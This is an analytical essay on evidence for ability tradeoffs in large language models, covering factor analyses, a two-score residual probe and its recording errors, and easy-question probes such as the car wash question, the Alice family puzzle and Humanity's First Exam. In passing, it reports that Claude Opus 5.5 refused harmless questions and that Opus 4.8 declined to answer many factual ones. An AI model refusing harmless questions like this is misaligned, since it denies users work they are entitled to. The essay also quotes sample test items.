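Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much of the agreement between test scores is due to time. For 19 models with scores on the same five tests, the average correlation between tests was 0.82. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and kept only the residuals, which are how far each model scored above or below the trend for its date. The average correlation fell to 0.71, and all ten pairs of tests were still positively correlated.

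Model size probably explains part of what remains, since models released in the same month can differ greatly in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models in which the most important underlying ability correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

Another way to study these patterns is principal component analysis, which condenses many correlated scores into a few new ones. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If scores on all the tests rise together, every weight is positive and the component roughly measures general ability. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

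In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics test. Similar analyses of different tests and models found that the main factor accounts for more of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with up to two smaller factors that are also larger than random data would produce.

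Most of these tests measure abilities with checkable answers, so the results don't show how reasoning ability relates to tact or safe refusal. Creativity is a partial exception. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. Models that are more creative in one domain therefore tend to be more creative in the others, but this doesn't show whether better reasoners are more or less creative.

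### The "Claudiness" dimension

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis has large positive weights on tests of agent tasks, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and large negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest mathematics test. The analyst showed these weights to a colleague, who recognized them as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

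The method requires some opposite signs, so the signs alone don't show that agent skills compete with vision and mathematics. The first component's weights are all positive, so the second must have some negative weights to be uncorrelated with it. With two positively correlated tests on the same scale, the first component is always their sum and the second their difference. If the correlation is 0.72, the sum accounts for 86% of the variation and the difference for 14%. The second component would give the tests opposite signs even if their scores differed only because of random error.

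The method does not force Claude models to cluster at one end, so the clustering is evidence about Anthropic's models, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning. The five lowest-scoring models are the reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini and three versions of GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. Epoch AI also kept only each model's best score across its reasoning settings, so the analysis can't show the effect of longer reasoning. The component was only borderline significant compared with components from random data.

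Epoch AI uses the result to discuss two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, many tasks depend on one underlying ability, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI considers the Claudiness dimension weak evidence for the contingent world, where limited effort alone could explain why Claude was weaker at mathematics.

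Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's scores in the two subjects with its general index. Most generations of Claude were better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general index would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 kept the software advantage, but their mathematics scores were within one point of the general index. This suggests that strength in software doesn't require weakness in mathematics. These are relative scores, so even the earlier gaps don't mean that a Claude model was worse at mathematics than its predecessor.

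### A probe built from two scores

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, proposes a much simpler method that needs only two public scores for each model: SWE-bench Verified for software repair and GPQA Diamond for graduate-level science. Across 34 models from ten developers, the scores have a correlation of 0.72. The line that best fits them is

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE + 46.4

Each model's residual, h, is its actual GPQA score minus the score on the line. For Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8 on SWE-bench Verified and 91.3 on GPQA Diamond,

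h = 91.3 − (0.513 × 80.8 + 46.4) = about +3.4

Amin interprets h as the model's emphasis, and calls a model "coding-rich" if h is below −5, "reasoning-rich" if it is above +5, and balanced in between. A residual of more than 10 points in either direction triggers an "excursion alert", a sign that the developer may have favoured one ability over the other.

The arithmetic is easy to repeat, but the thresholds are too low for data this scattered. The residuals have a typical size of 8.2 points, so if they were normally distributed, about 54% of models would be more than 5 points from the line and 22% would be more than 10 points from it. In Amin's table, 18 of the 34 models (53%) exceed the first threshold, which is too many for the label to be much of a warning, and eight (24%) exceed the second.

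Amin puts the most emphasis on the excursion of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has a residual of −13.1. The paper's 95% prediction interval, which should contain about 95% of individual models, extends 16.2 points on either side of the line, so Sonnet 4.6 is within it. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a larger residual in the table, −26.2, and is outside the interval, but about one or two models in 34 should fall outside it by chance.

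Five models released after Amin fitted the line also fell inside the interval, which Amin counts as confirmation. This is a weak test because the interval is so wide. For a model that scores 80 on SWE-bench Verified, it includes every GPQA score from about 71 to 100. The labels will also stop working as scores approach the maximum. At 95 on SWE-bench Verified, the line gives a GPQA score of 95.1, so even a model with a perfect GPQA score would be labelled "balanced".

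A residual inside the interval can still reflect a real difference. Random error on a 198-question test is usually much smaller than 8 points, so many of the residuals must come from the models, the test settings or mistakes in recording the scores. For Sonnet 4.6, the cause seems to be a recording mistake.

### Errors in the recorded scores

Amin's table gives Sonnet 4.6 a GPQA Diamond score of 74.1. Anthropic reports 89.9, averaged over ten runs, and Epoch AI lists 87. With Anthropic's figure, the residual is +2.7 and there is no excursion.

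Two of the DeepSeek scores appear to come from the wrong benchmark. Amin lists GPQA scores of 66.2 for DeepSeek-V2.5 and 75.9 for DeepSeek-V3. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), those are the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, and their GPQA Diamond scores are much lower. There are smaller differences for the later V3.2, whose scores appear in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). This table compares Amin's figures with the developers' own, using Amin's line throughout:

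| Model | Amin's SWE and GPQA | Amin's h | Developer's SWE and GPQA | Recalculated h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.8, 66.2 | +11.2 | 22.6, 41.3 | −16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0, 75.9 | +8.0 | 42.0, 59.1 | −8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.4, 79.9 | −4.7 | 73.1, 82.4 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6, 74.1 | −13.1 | 79.6, 89.9 | +2.7 |

These corrections undo two of the paper's main findings. Amin reports that DeepSeek moved from reasoning-rich to coding-first over four releases, with h falling from +11.2 in the first to −4.7 in the last. With the correct scores, h rises from −16.7 to −1.5. Amin also reports that Anthropic shifted towards coding with Sonnet 4.6 and back with Opus 4.6. This finding relies on an incorrect score and puts the two models in the wrong order, because Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.6 already include Opus 4.6 for comparison.

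The errors also affect the fitted line. Correcting the errors for these four models and refitting raises the correlation from 0.72 to about 0.85 and the slope from 0.51 to about 0.72. Since h is a distance from the line, it changes for every other model too. Opus 4.6's h drops from +3.4 to about +0.9, although its own scores stay the same.

Amin also fitted a separate line for each developer and treated the slope as a measure of the quality of that developer's training recipe. Google's slope was 1.15 and DeepSeek's was 0.23. With the corrected scores, DeepSeek's slope is about 0.80, so most of the apparent difference in quality came from the incorrect entries.

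### From residuals to causes

Even with correct scores, a residual doesn't reveal why a model is where it is. Amin splits h into three parts:

h = effect of pretraining + effect of post-training + effect of architecture

Post-training here covers everything after pretraining, including how much the model reasons when answering. The two benchmark scores determine only the sum of the pretraining and post-training effects. A residual of +3 could be +3 from pretraining and 0 from post-training, or +10 from pretraining and −7 from post-training.

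Amin separates the effects of pretraining and post-training mainly by how long a change lasts, attributing shifts that persist over several releases to pretraining and shifts that soon reverse to post-training. But a developer can keep the same post-training methods for several releases, or change its pretraining data and then change it back. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same pretrained base, yet Amin attributes the whole sequence from V2.5 to V3.2 to pretraining, including a fall of almost six points from V3 to R1. Amin's explanation is also hard to test because it can fit a change in either direction. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro later had a positive residual, Amin suggested a new pretraining balance with post-training changes on top.

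The paper's most direct evidence is a comparison of GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort, in which h rises by 7.8 points. Amin lists the same SWE-bench score, 77.2, for both settings, so the rise in h comes entirely from the GPQA score, which goes from 84.2 to 92.0. The comparison therefore doesn't show how extra reasoning affects the balance between the two skills.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) provides a better comparison, with both scores for V4-Pro in three modes:

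| Amount of reasoning | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 73.6 | 72.9 | −11.3 |
| Middle | 79.4 | 89.1 | +2.0 |
| Most | 80.6 | 90.1 | +2.4 |

The model's weights are the same in every mode, but h changes by almost 14 points, enough to turn an excursion alert into a balanced result. This supports Amin's claim that reasoning effort can change h. Two developers with the same priorities can therefore appear to have different ones if they report scores at different reasoning settings. Both scores rose, so a large change in h doesn't require a loss in either skill.

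Amin explains much of this through an analogy with physics, comparing pretraining to doping (which changes a material's composition), post-training to an applied magnetic field, and architecture to mechanical strain. A physicist can vary the field while keeping the composition fixed, and measure each separately. Outsiders can't do that with a closed model's pretraining and post-training, so the analogy gives them names for the three parts but no way to measure them.

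The physics also leads to a mistake about the fitted line. Amin says that the line doubles as a boundary between phases in which abilities cooperate or compete, and gives the boundary as

GPQA = √(0.513 × SWE)

with scores written as fractions. For Opus 4.6, this formula gives 64%, while the fitted line gives 88%. The two share the number 0.513 but are different curves. All but one of the 34 models are above the boundary, whereas the fitted line runs through the middle of them. Amin calls the physics optional, and the calculation of h doesn't depend on it. The advice to developers does depend on the causal labels, however. Amin cautions that h is descriptive but also claims that it "tells you what to change", which the evidence doesn't support.

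### How a positive correlation can hide a tradeoff

Amin describes abilities as cooperating when their scores are positively correlated across models. A made-up example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose each model has a general ability g and an emphasis s, and its scores are

coding = g + s

science = g − s

Suppose also that g and s are unrelated, and that their standard deviations across models are 10 and 4. Each score then has a variance of 10² + 4² = 116, and the covariance between the scores is 10² − 4² = 84. Their correlation is

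r = (100 − 16) / (100 + 16) = 0.72

This matches Amin's correlation, even though among models with the same general ability, a model that scores one point higher in coding scores one point lower in science. The correlation is positive only because the models differ much more in general ability than in how much they emphasize one skill over the other.

The same correlation can also arise without any conflict. This happens if two unrelated influences replace the single emphasis, one on coding and one on science, each with a standard deviation of 6.2. The correlation is then 100 / (100 + 38), which is again 0.72. Among models with the same general ability, a high coding score now doesn't help predict the science score. The correlation alone can't distinguish this case from the first one, and neither can the first principal component's share of the variation, which is 86% in both.

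The example also shows that the residual h is a flawed measure of emphasis, because it mixes emphasis with general ability. In the first case, the fitted line has a slope of 0.72, so a perfectly balanced model that is 10 points above average on both tests would get h = 10 − 0.72 × 10 = +2.8 and would seem to lean towards science.

Amin predicts that the correlation between the two benchmarks will stay above 0.5 in any group of more than 30 leading models until May 2027. The prediction is testable, but even if it holds, it won't show whether improving one skill harms the other.

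To correct for this, researchers can compare models with the same general ability (g), but they have to estimate g because they can't observe it directly. If they estimate it as the average of the same two test scores, a model that is 3 points above its average in coding must be 3 points below it in science. Across models, these differences from the average therefore have a correlation of −1 whether or not there is a tradeoff.

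With more tests, the effect is weaker but doesn't disappear. If K tests contribute equally and have similar variation left over, subtracting their average forces the remaining correlations to average

−1 / (K − 1)

which is −0.25 for five tests. When Krakauer removed the first principal component from the scores on five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer treats the negative correlations as evidence of specialization beneath general ability, but the subtraction alone can explain almost the whole average.

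After the general component was subtracted, graduate-level science had a correlation of +0.59 with competition mathematics and −0.80 with grade-school arithmetic. Advanced reasoning may conflict with simple, step-by-step work, but differences in difficulty could produce a similar pattern, because models that are near a perfect score on an easy test have room to improve only on harder ones. When Krakauer removed the time trend but kept the general component, the correlation between science and grade-school arithmetic was +0.47.

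Krakauer also looked for a change when reasoning models arrived. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The drop is consistent with reasoning training making models more specialized. But the later group has only four models, and Krakauer says there is too little data to confirm a second factor.

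Before-and-after experiments and tests that switch reasoning on and off avoid much of this difficulty. A statistical study would need to approximate these controlled comparisons, for instance by estimating general ability from a separate set of tests and comparing models of similar size and release date. It would also need scores for tact, caution and other protected properties.

### Negative correlations have the same weakness

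A negative correlation between two scores can appear without any tradeoff, because some third factor may raise one and lower the other. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.989 between reasoning and truthfulness scores across the Pythia family of eight base models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The reasoning scores come from HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. The truthfulness scores come from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

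In larger models from several families, the correlation between reasoning and truthfulness is positive. Amin concludes that the two compete in small models and reinforce each other in large ones, with the change at about 3.5 billion parameters in Pythia. That estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 2.9 billion to 13.4 billion, and the change occurs at very different sizes in other families.

Model size could explain the correlation. A larger model may learn more about how passages continue but also absorb more of the misconceptions in its training text. This would raise its HellaSwag score and lower its TruthfulQA score without either change causing the other. Any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions across a series of eight models will have a correlation near −1. The result also concerns base models, so it isn't evidence about reasoning training.

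Amin tried to account for each model's network width by dividing both scores by it, and the Pythia correlation changed from −0.989 to +0.963. But dividing two scores by the same growing number can itself make them rise and fall together. Amin acknowledges this problem and offers separate measurements of the models' internal activity in support. Those measurements may help explain how small models process information, but the reversal is not good evidence by itself.

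*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in games that set individual gain against the common good. In the prisoner's dilemma used in *CoopEval*, two players each earn 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 points and the other player earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

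Tewolde and colleagues tested six model configurations on this game and three similar ones. In single-round games, all the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Turning reasoning on or off made little difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which was tested both ways. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though it usually defected in a game about contributing to a shared fund.

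These results don't support a simple link between reasoning and selfishness. GPT-4o differs from the others in age, size and training, and several of the models that defected were not using reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even ordinary models on text written by reasoning models. If so, reasoning training could indirectly affect a model's behavior even when its reasoning is turned off.

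The result is even harder to interpret as a loss of good conduct because the researchers told every model to maximize its own points, so defecting in a single round was the correct way to follow the instruction. GPT-4o's cooperation did not always reflect goodwill either, since in some cases it identified its best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

When the researchers changed the rules so that cooperating could raise a player's own payoff, the recent models often cooperated. In the basic games, average payoffs were only 7% of the way from the level under universal defection to the level under full cooperation. When players could agree on binding payments to each other, that figure rose to 80%, and GPT-4o earned less than any of the recent models. The recent models could evidently use cooperative strategies when these served their assigned goal. To test whether reasoning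 training makes models less cooperative by default, researchers would need to leave the goal unspecified and compare the same model before and after the training.

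## Simple questions used as probes

A probe is a small, easy-to-run test of one property. Amin's residual is a probe calculated from two published scores, but most probes are questions that people find easy. Headline benchmarks consist of hard problems, so they can miss the failures of a model that solves hard problems but gets simple ones wrong. Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it an easy question on the day it comes out.

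A wrong answer is harder to interpret. Reasoning training may have damaged an ability the model once had, or earlier models may have lacked it too.

### What makes a good probe

A useful probe has five features:

- A clear right answer, so that grading doesn't depend on taste.
- Many variants, because a model can get one wording right or wrong by luck. The author has to choose the details with care. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, her brother has three sisters, so a model that merely repeats the number of brothers will be right for the wrong reason.
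- A human baseline, since the person who writes a question is a poor judge of how easy it is.
- An older or less trained model that answers the same questions under the same settings.
- Protection against training. The author can keep the questions private or generate new ones for each test.

Few probes have all five. The comparison with another model is the most often missing, and without it a probe can't reveal a tradeoff.

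### The car wash question

One simple question asks whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away if your car is dirty. You have to drive, because the car needs to be there, but the short distance makes walking seem sensible, and language models often recommend it. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks put this question to chatbots through their consumer apps, starting with 20 runs on nine systems in March 2026. By 3 May there were 89 runs, of which 34 (38%) had failed.

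The failure rate rose from 34% in the first 38 runs to 41% in the 51 runs added in May. The increase came from ten May runs that tested models from companies new to the experiment. Seven of those runs failed. Of the other 41 May runs, 14 failed, which is again 34%, so the increase isn't a sign that models were getting worse.

Reasoning helped most of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 failed with thinking off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. With thinking off, all four gave the same wrong answer word for word, so their failures may be one result rather than four. DeepSeek's R1 showed the opposite effect in April. It reached the right answer in its written reasoning, but then treated the question as a riddle and ended with "walk". It answered correctly in May.

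The results for two Mistral models are only weak evidence of a drop between versions. In March, Mistral 3 answered correctly in two of its three modes. By May, the French company Mistral had made Medium 3.5 the default in its chat app, and that model answered correctly in none of its three. But chorrocks ran the question only once in each mode. If the two models were equally likely to answer correctly and two of the six runs succeeded, both successes would come from the older model one time in five. There is also no measure of what the newer model did better, so even a real drop would not be enough to show a tradeoff.

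These runs predate the leading models of late 2026 and include no human baseline. The question is best treated as a demonstration that a model can miss the point of a request.

### The same puzzle with different numbers

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) goes further by systematically varying the numbers in a family puzzle. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The study used four versions that differ only in the two numbers, both seven or lower, and collected at least 30 answers from each model for every combination of version and prompt style.

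A model that understood the puzzle should do about equally well on all four versions. With three different styles of prompt, GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Someone who tried only one version could have concluded that GPT-4 had mastered the puzzle or that it couldn't solve it at all.

The researchers then kept the opening sentence and asked easier questions:

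| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 |

Models answered these questions reliably whatever the numbers, so they could read the sentence, add, and count Alice among the girls. The third question has the same answer as the original puzzle. In the original, the models failed at the step of considering the family from the brother's point of view.

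Reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did clearly better than ordinary ones, but their scores still varied a lot from version to version. Even s1.1-32B, trained on a small set of unrelated worked solutions, had a higher average than ordinary models. The same model lost more than half of its instruction-following score in Zhao and colleagues' audit. This kind of training seems to have helped with the puzzle and hurt instruction following, so one probe is not a reliable substitute for another.

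### Longer tasks and altered puzzles

Adding more steps can also make an easy task harder, even when each step is as easy as before. If a model counts each item correctly 99% of the time, it will count 10 items correctly about 90% of the time, but 100 items only about 37% of the time.

In 2025, researchers generated such problems for counting, formal logic, proofs and travel planning. Reasoning models still failed consistently as the problems got larger. The causes resembled those already known from ordinary models: shortcuts based on superficial patterns, mistakes in intermediate steps, and trouble with long texts. Reasoning training had not removed these weaknesses, but the similarity gives no reason to think it caused them.

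The same researchers simplified famous puzzles until the answer was trivial. A river-crossing puzzle, for example, becomes trivial if the boat can carry everything at once. Models that solved the original puzzles tended to fail the simplified ones, often by reproducing the memorized solution. They could apply the same logic when the description was unfamiliar, so the famous wording was part of the problem. This kind of probe is useful because it can reveal errors caused by a model's familiarity with a puzzle.

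### Obscure facts

Some probes ask for facts that few people know but anyone can check, such as the year Hunan Normal University was founded (1938). A model can't work out the date by reasoning, so the question tests whether the model has learned it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) introduces 1,400 such questions in seven tiers of increasing obscurity.

Six models of increasing size set the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7 billion doesn't. Li's main aim was to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Across 93 open models, size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores:

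share right = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

A tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points.

Among the successive releases that Li tested is a clear drop between two of OpenAI's smallest models. These are their results on the third tier:

| | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 75.4% | 59.0% |
| Wrong | 3% | 12% |
| No answer | about 22% | about 29% |

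With nearly 200 questions in the tier, a 16-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Greater caution can't explain it either, because the newer model gave four times as many wrong answers.

A smaller model is the more likely explanation for the drop. On the full test, the two models scored 45.9% and 40.0%, which the formula converts to about 23 billion and 10 billion parameters. OpenAI hasn't published either size, and each estimate could be off by a factor of three, so the difference in size is plausible but unconfirmed. Li instead suggests a different approach to distillation. Damage from newer reasoning training fits less well because the score for the next size up rose from 55.5% for GPT-5 Mini to 64.4% for GPT-5.4 Mini, although the full-size model's score fell by 3.5 points.

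Broader evidence also counts against reasoning training as the cause. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the period in which reasoning training spread. Among models of equal size, factual scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.33. In a smaller set of open models, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about two points a month at equal size. If better reasoning had displaced factual knowledge, newer models should score lower on factual questions than older ones of the same size. Li found no such decline, though better training data could have hidden a small loss.

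Turning thinking on had little effect. It raised the score in 18 of 30 pairs, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. It did not help on the most obscure questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points with thinking on, mainly because it declined to answer more often.

This probe is hard to interpret for cautious models that often refuse to answer, because it gives no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On the fifth tier, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 77% of questions correctly and 7% wrongly. Opus 4.8 answered 41% correctly and 4% wrongly, and left more than half unanswered. Opus 4.8 may still know the facts that Opus 4.6 got right and be suppressing them, but the test can't distinguish this from not knowing them.

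### Humanity's First Exam

The most thorough collection of easy questions is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions in 20 categories, such as counting mugs in a picture, following a formatting rule or putting a list in order. Images accompany 316 of the questions.

The researchers started from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions that each tested a single skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. They then wrote variants of each question, for example by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. At least one of seven models had to get each variant wrong.

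Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper. They were right 80% of the time, which shows that question writers can misjudge what is easy. The researchers removed every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, then a further 115 families of questions with ambiguous wording, wrong answers or other faults. This left 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. On the remaining originals, people were right 91% of the time and typically took about a minute per question.

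Each model answered every question six times, without tools. If it was right c times out of six, its consistency on that question is the chance that four attempts drawn from the six were all right:

consistency = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. This gives 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the results for a family's four questions gives the chance of being right on all 16 attempts. The standard is severe. A model that makes one mistake in 24 attempts at a family is right 96% of the time but has a consistency of only 33%.

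| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on one try but averaged 86% on consistency. Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29 points behind on consistency. Part of this shortfall came from refusing harmless questions. Without those refusals, its consistency would have been about 67%.

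Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, because in nearly every family they answered at least one question correctly at least once. This is a generous test, since one right answer to any of a family's four questions is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's results barely varied between tries. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of individual questions and right all four times on 97.5%. It almost always got about 11 questions wrong, and if each was in a different family, they would account for its whole shortfall in the consistency score. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent, with 83.6% and 52.6% on the same two measures. The consistency score doesn't separate questions a model almost always gets wrong from those it gets right only some of the time, and a developer would fix these two problems in different ways.

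The human baseline also covers only the original questions, so it doesn't measure how easy the variants are for people. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three questions. That variant passed a manual check, but it could also be harder for people. The baseline doesn't measure whether people answer consistently, either. A person who is right 91% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 attempts right only about 21% of the time.

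An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to mistakes in visual perception, and a second judge put the share at 72%. Images accompany 58% of the questions, so some of this concentration is to be expected. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects, and many answers were off by one. People showed the reverse pattern, doing best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, where models did best.

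More reasoning helped with text much more than with images. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's consistency on visual questions fell from 62.1% to 47.9% at its highest effort. The extra reasoning may have done harm, but this result rests on 51 families, and with so many models and categories, a few large changes will arise by chance.

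### False premises

Some easy questions contain a false assumption that the model should point out. The exam includes 12 of these, in three families, which test whether a model recognizes that something never happened or doesn't exist. Greater reasoning effort raised consistency on them by almost 20 points on average across the 18 models. Longer thinking therefore seems to help, though three families are too few to say how much.

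People also fall for false premises. One candidate question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty. Kelly and colleagues dropped questions like this from the exam because people failed them, which may be why so few are left. Across the exam, about 8% of wrong answers came from accepting a false premise or solving the familiar version of an altered puzzle.

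OpenAI's test with missing chart images, on which GPT-5 Thinking did far better than o3, is a probe of the same kind.

### A weakness or a tradeoff

The main objection to easy questions as evidence of a tradeoff is that a wrong answer shows only a weakness. Unless an older or less trained model did better on the same question, nothing was lost. Here is what each probe offers by way of comparison:

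| Probe | Comparison available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car wash | A default model and its replacement | Possible drop, but three runs each |
| Family puzzle | Reasoning models and ordinary models | Reasoning models better |
| Longer tasks | Earlier findings on ordinary models | Both kinds fail |
| Obscure facts | Earlier releases, and open models of equal size | One clear drop, no general decline |
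| Missing images | An earlier reasoning model | Large improvement |
| Humanity's First Exam | Earlier releases | Mostly improvement |

None of these comparisons uses the same model immediately before and after reasoning training. Such a comparison would be easy to run, since several open reasoning models and the chat models they came from are freely available.

The exam's comparison with earlier releases is the widest. Kelly and colleagues ran 11 older models for reference, which makes it possible to follow several product lines. These are the percentages for being right on all 16 attempts:

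| Line | Versions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 5.6, 6.1, 6.2 | 54.2 → 79.1 → 86.9 |
| GPT Luna | 5.6, 6 | 28.6 → 25.6 |
| Claude Opus | 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 36.9 → 47.3 → 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.6, 5, 5.5 | 24.6 → 32.9 → 67.6 |
| Gemini Flash | 3, 3.6, 3.8 | 31.7 → 44.7 → 56.8 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.1, 3.5 | 18.3 → 18.6 |

Four lines improved substantially. GPT Luna's change was well within the margin of error, and Flash-Lite stayed the same. If progress on hard problems generally weakened simple skills, these figures should be falling.

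The way the researchers chose the questions makes this result harder to interpret. Suppose two equally able models each fail 50 out of 1,000 easy questions, and their failures are independent. If someone posts online only the 50 questions that the newer model failed, the newer model scores zero on them and the older one scores about 95%, so the newer model appears much worse. Posting the older model's failures instead would reverse the result. Questions that go viral after a release are mostly ones the new model failed, because people are looking for its faults.

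The exam has the opposite bias because its questions were chosen from those that models available in the first half of 2026 failed, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This lowers those models' scores and exaggerates the later gains in their lines. The rise from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and the gains in the GPT Sol and Gemini Flash lines are more trustworthy, because none of those models was on the panels that had to fail the questions, though some are close relatives of models that were. Answers from the evaluated models were also used to check the questions and decide which variants to drop, so the selection may still have affected these lines. The newer Flash-Lite did no better than the older one on questions chosen partly because the older one failed them, so it might have done worse on a neutral set.

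Selecting questions that models fail is a reasonable way to find weaknesses. A fairer way to measure change would be to write the questions before looking at any model's answers, or to select equal numbers from the failures of the old model and the new one.

### How quickly public probes expire

A popular probe soon ends up in the text that developers collect for training. By April 2026, a Reddit discussion of the car wash question had more than 560 comments. In May, chorrocks tried the question on three Claude models in their adaptive mode, and all three passed, but chorrocks acknowledges that it might have been in their training data.

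Training on a puzzle can hide a model's weakness. Llama 3.1 8B scored about zero on the family puzzle, but did well on all the versions after Nezhurina and colleagues trained it on examples. They also found signs of leakage by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on versions of the puzzle published before and after the model came out. Changing the numbers therefore offers little protection once a template is well known.

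Leakage usually favours newer models, because their training data is more likely to include the question. It can make a real drop in ability look like an improvement. A drop that still appears on an old, famous question is more believable because it appears despite this advantage.

Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. Li announces the release of the questions but also argues that they should stay private, since leaked answers would inflate scores. Li's method offers better protection because it can produce a new set from other entities in a few hours. But the new set has to be about as difficult as the old one, and the only way to check is to give both sets to the same models.

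Private questions can also stop being useful simply because models improve. The exam's original questions were collected in May and June 2026. GPT-5.5, one of the models used to select them, later scored 84.5% on one try. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, leaving about a dozen questions on which a better model could improve.

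## How to tell whether a measured drop is real and matters

On 12 April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench tests, posted that Claude Opus 4.6 had become much worse. The model's accuracy on its hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth. BridgeMind took this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to VentureBeat, the post spread widely and became one of the main pieces of evidence in the public case against Anthropic.

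Before accepting even a 15-point drop as real, a reader needs to know how far the score could have moved by chance, how many tests people tried, whether both runs took place under the same conditions, and whether the test works. If the drop is real, statistics can only partly show how much it matters.

### Chance

A confidence interval rests on the standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the model's true success rate. For n independent right-or-wrong questions and a success rate p,

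standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3.0 points. Two equally good models will therefore differ by 4 points or more nearly one time in five.

BridgeMind's scores are much less precise than that. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. If each task is scored as right or wrong, the standard errors are about 15 and 8.5 points. The difference between the scores then has a standard error of about 17 points, which is larger than the 15-point drop.

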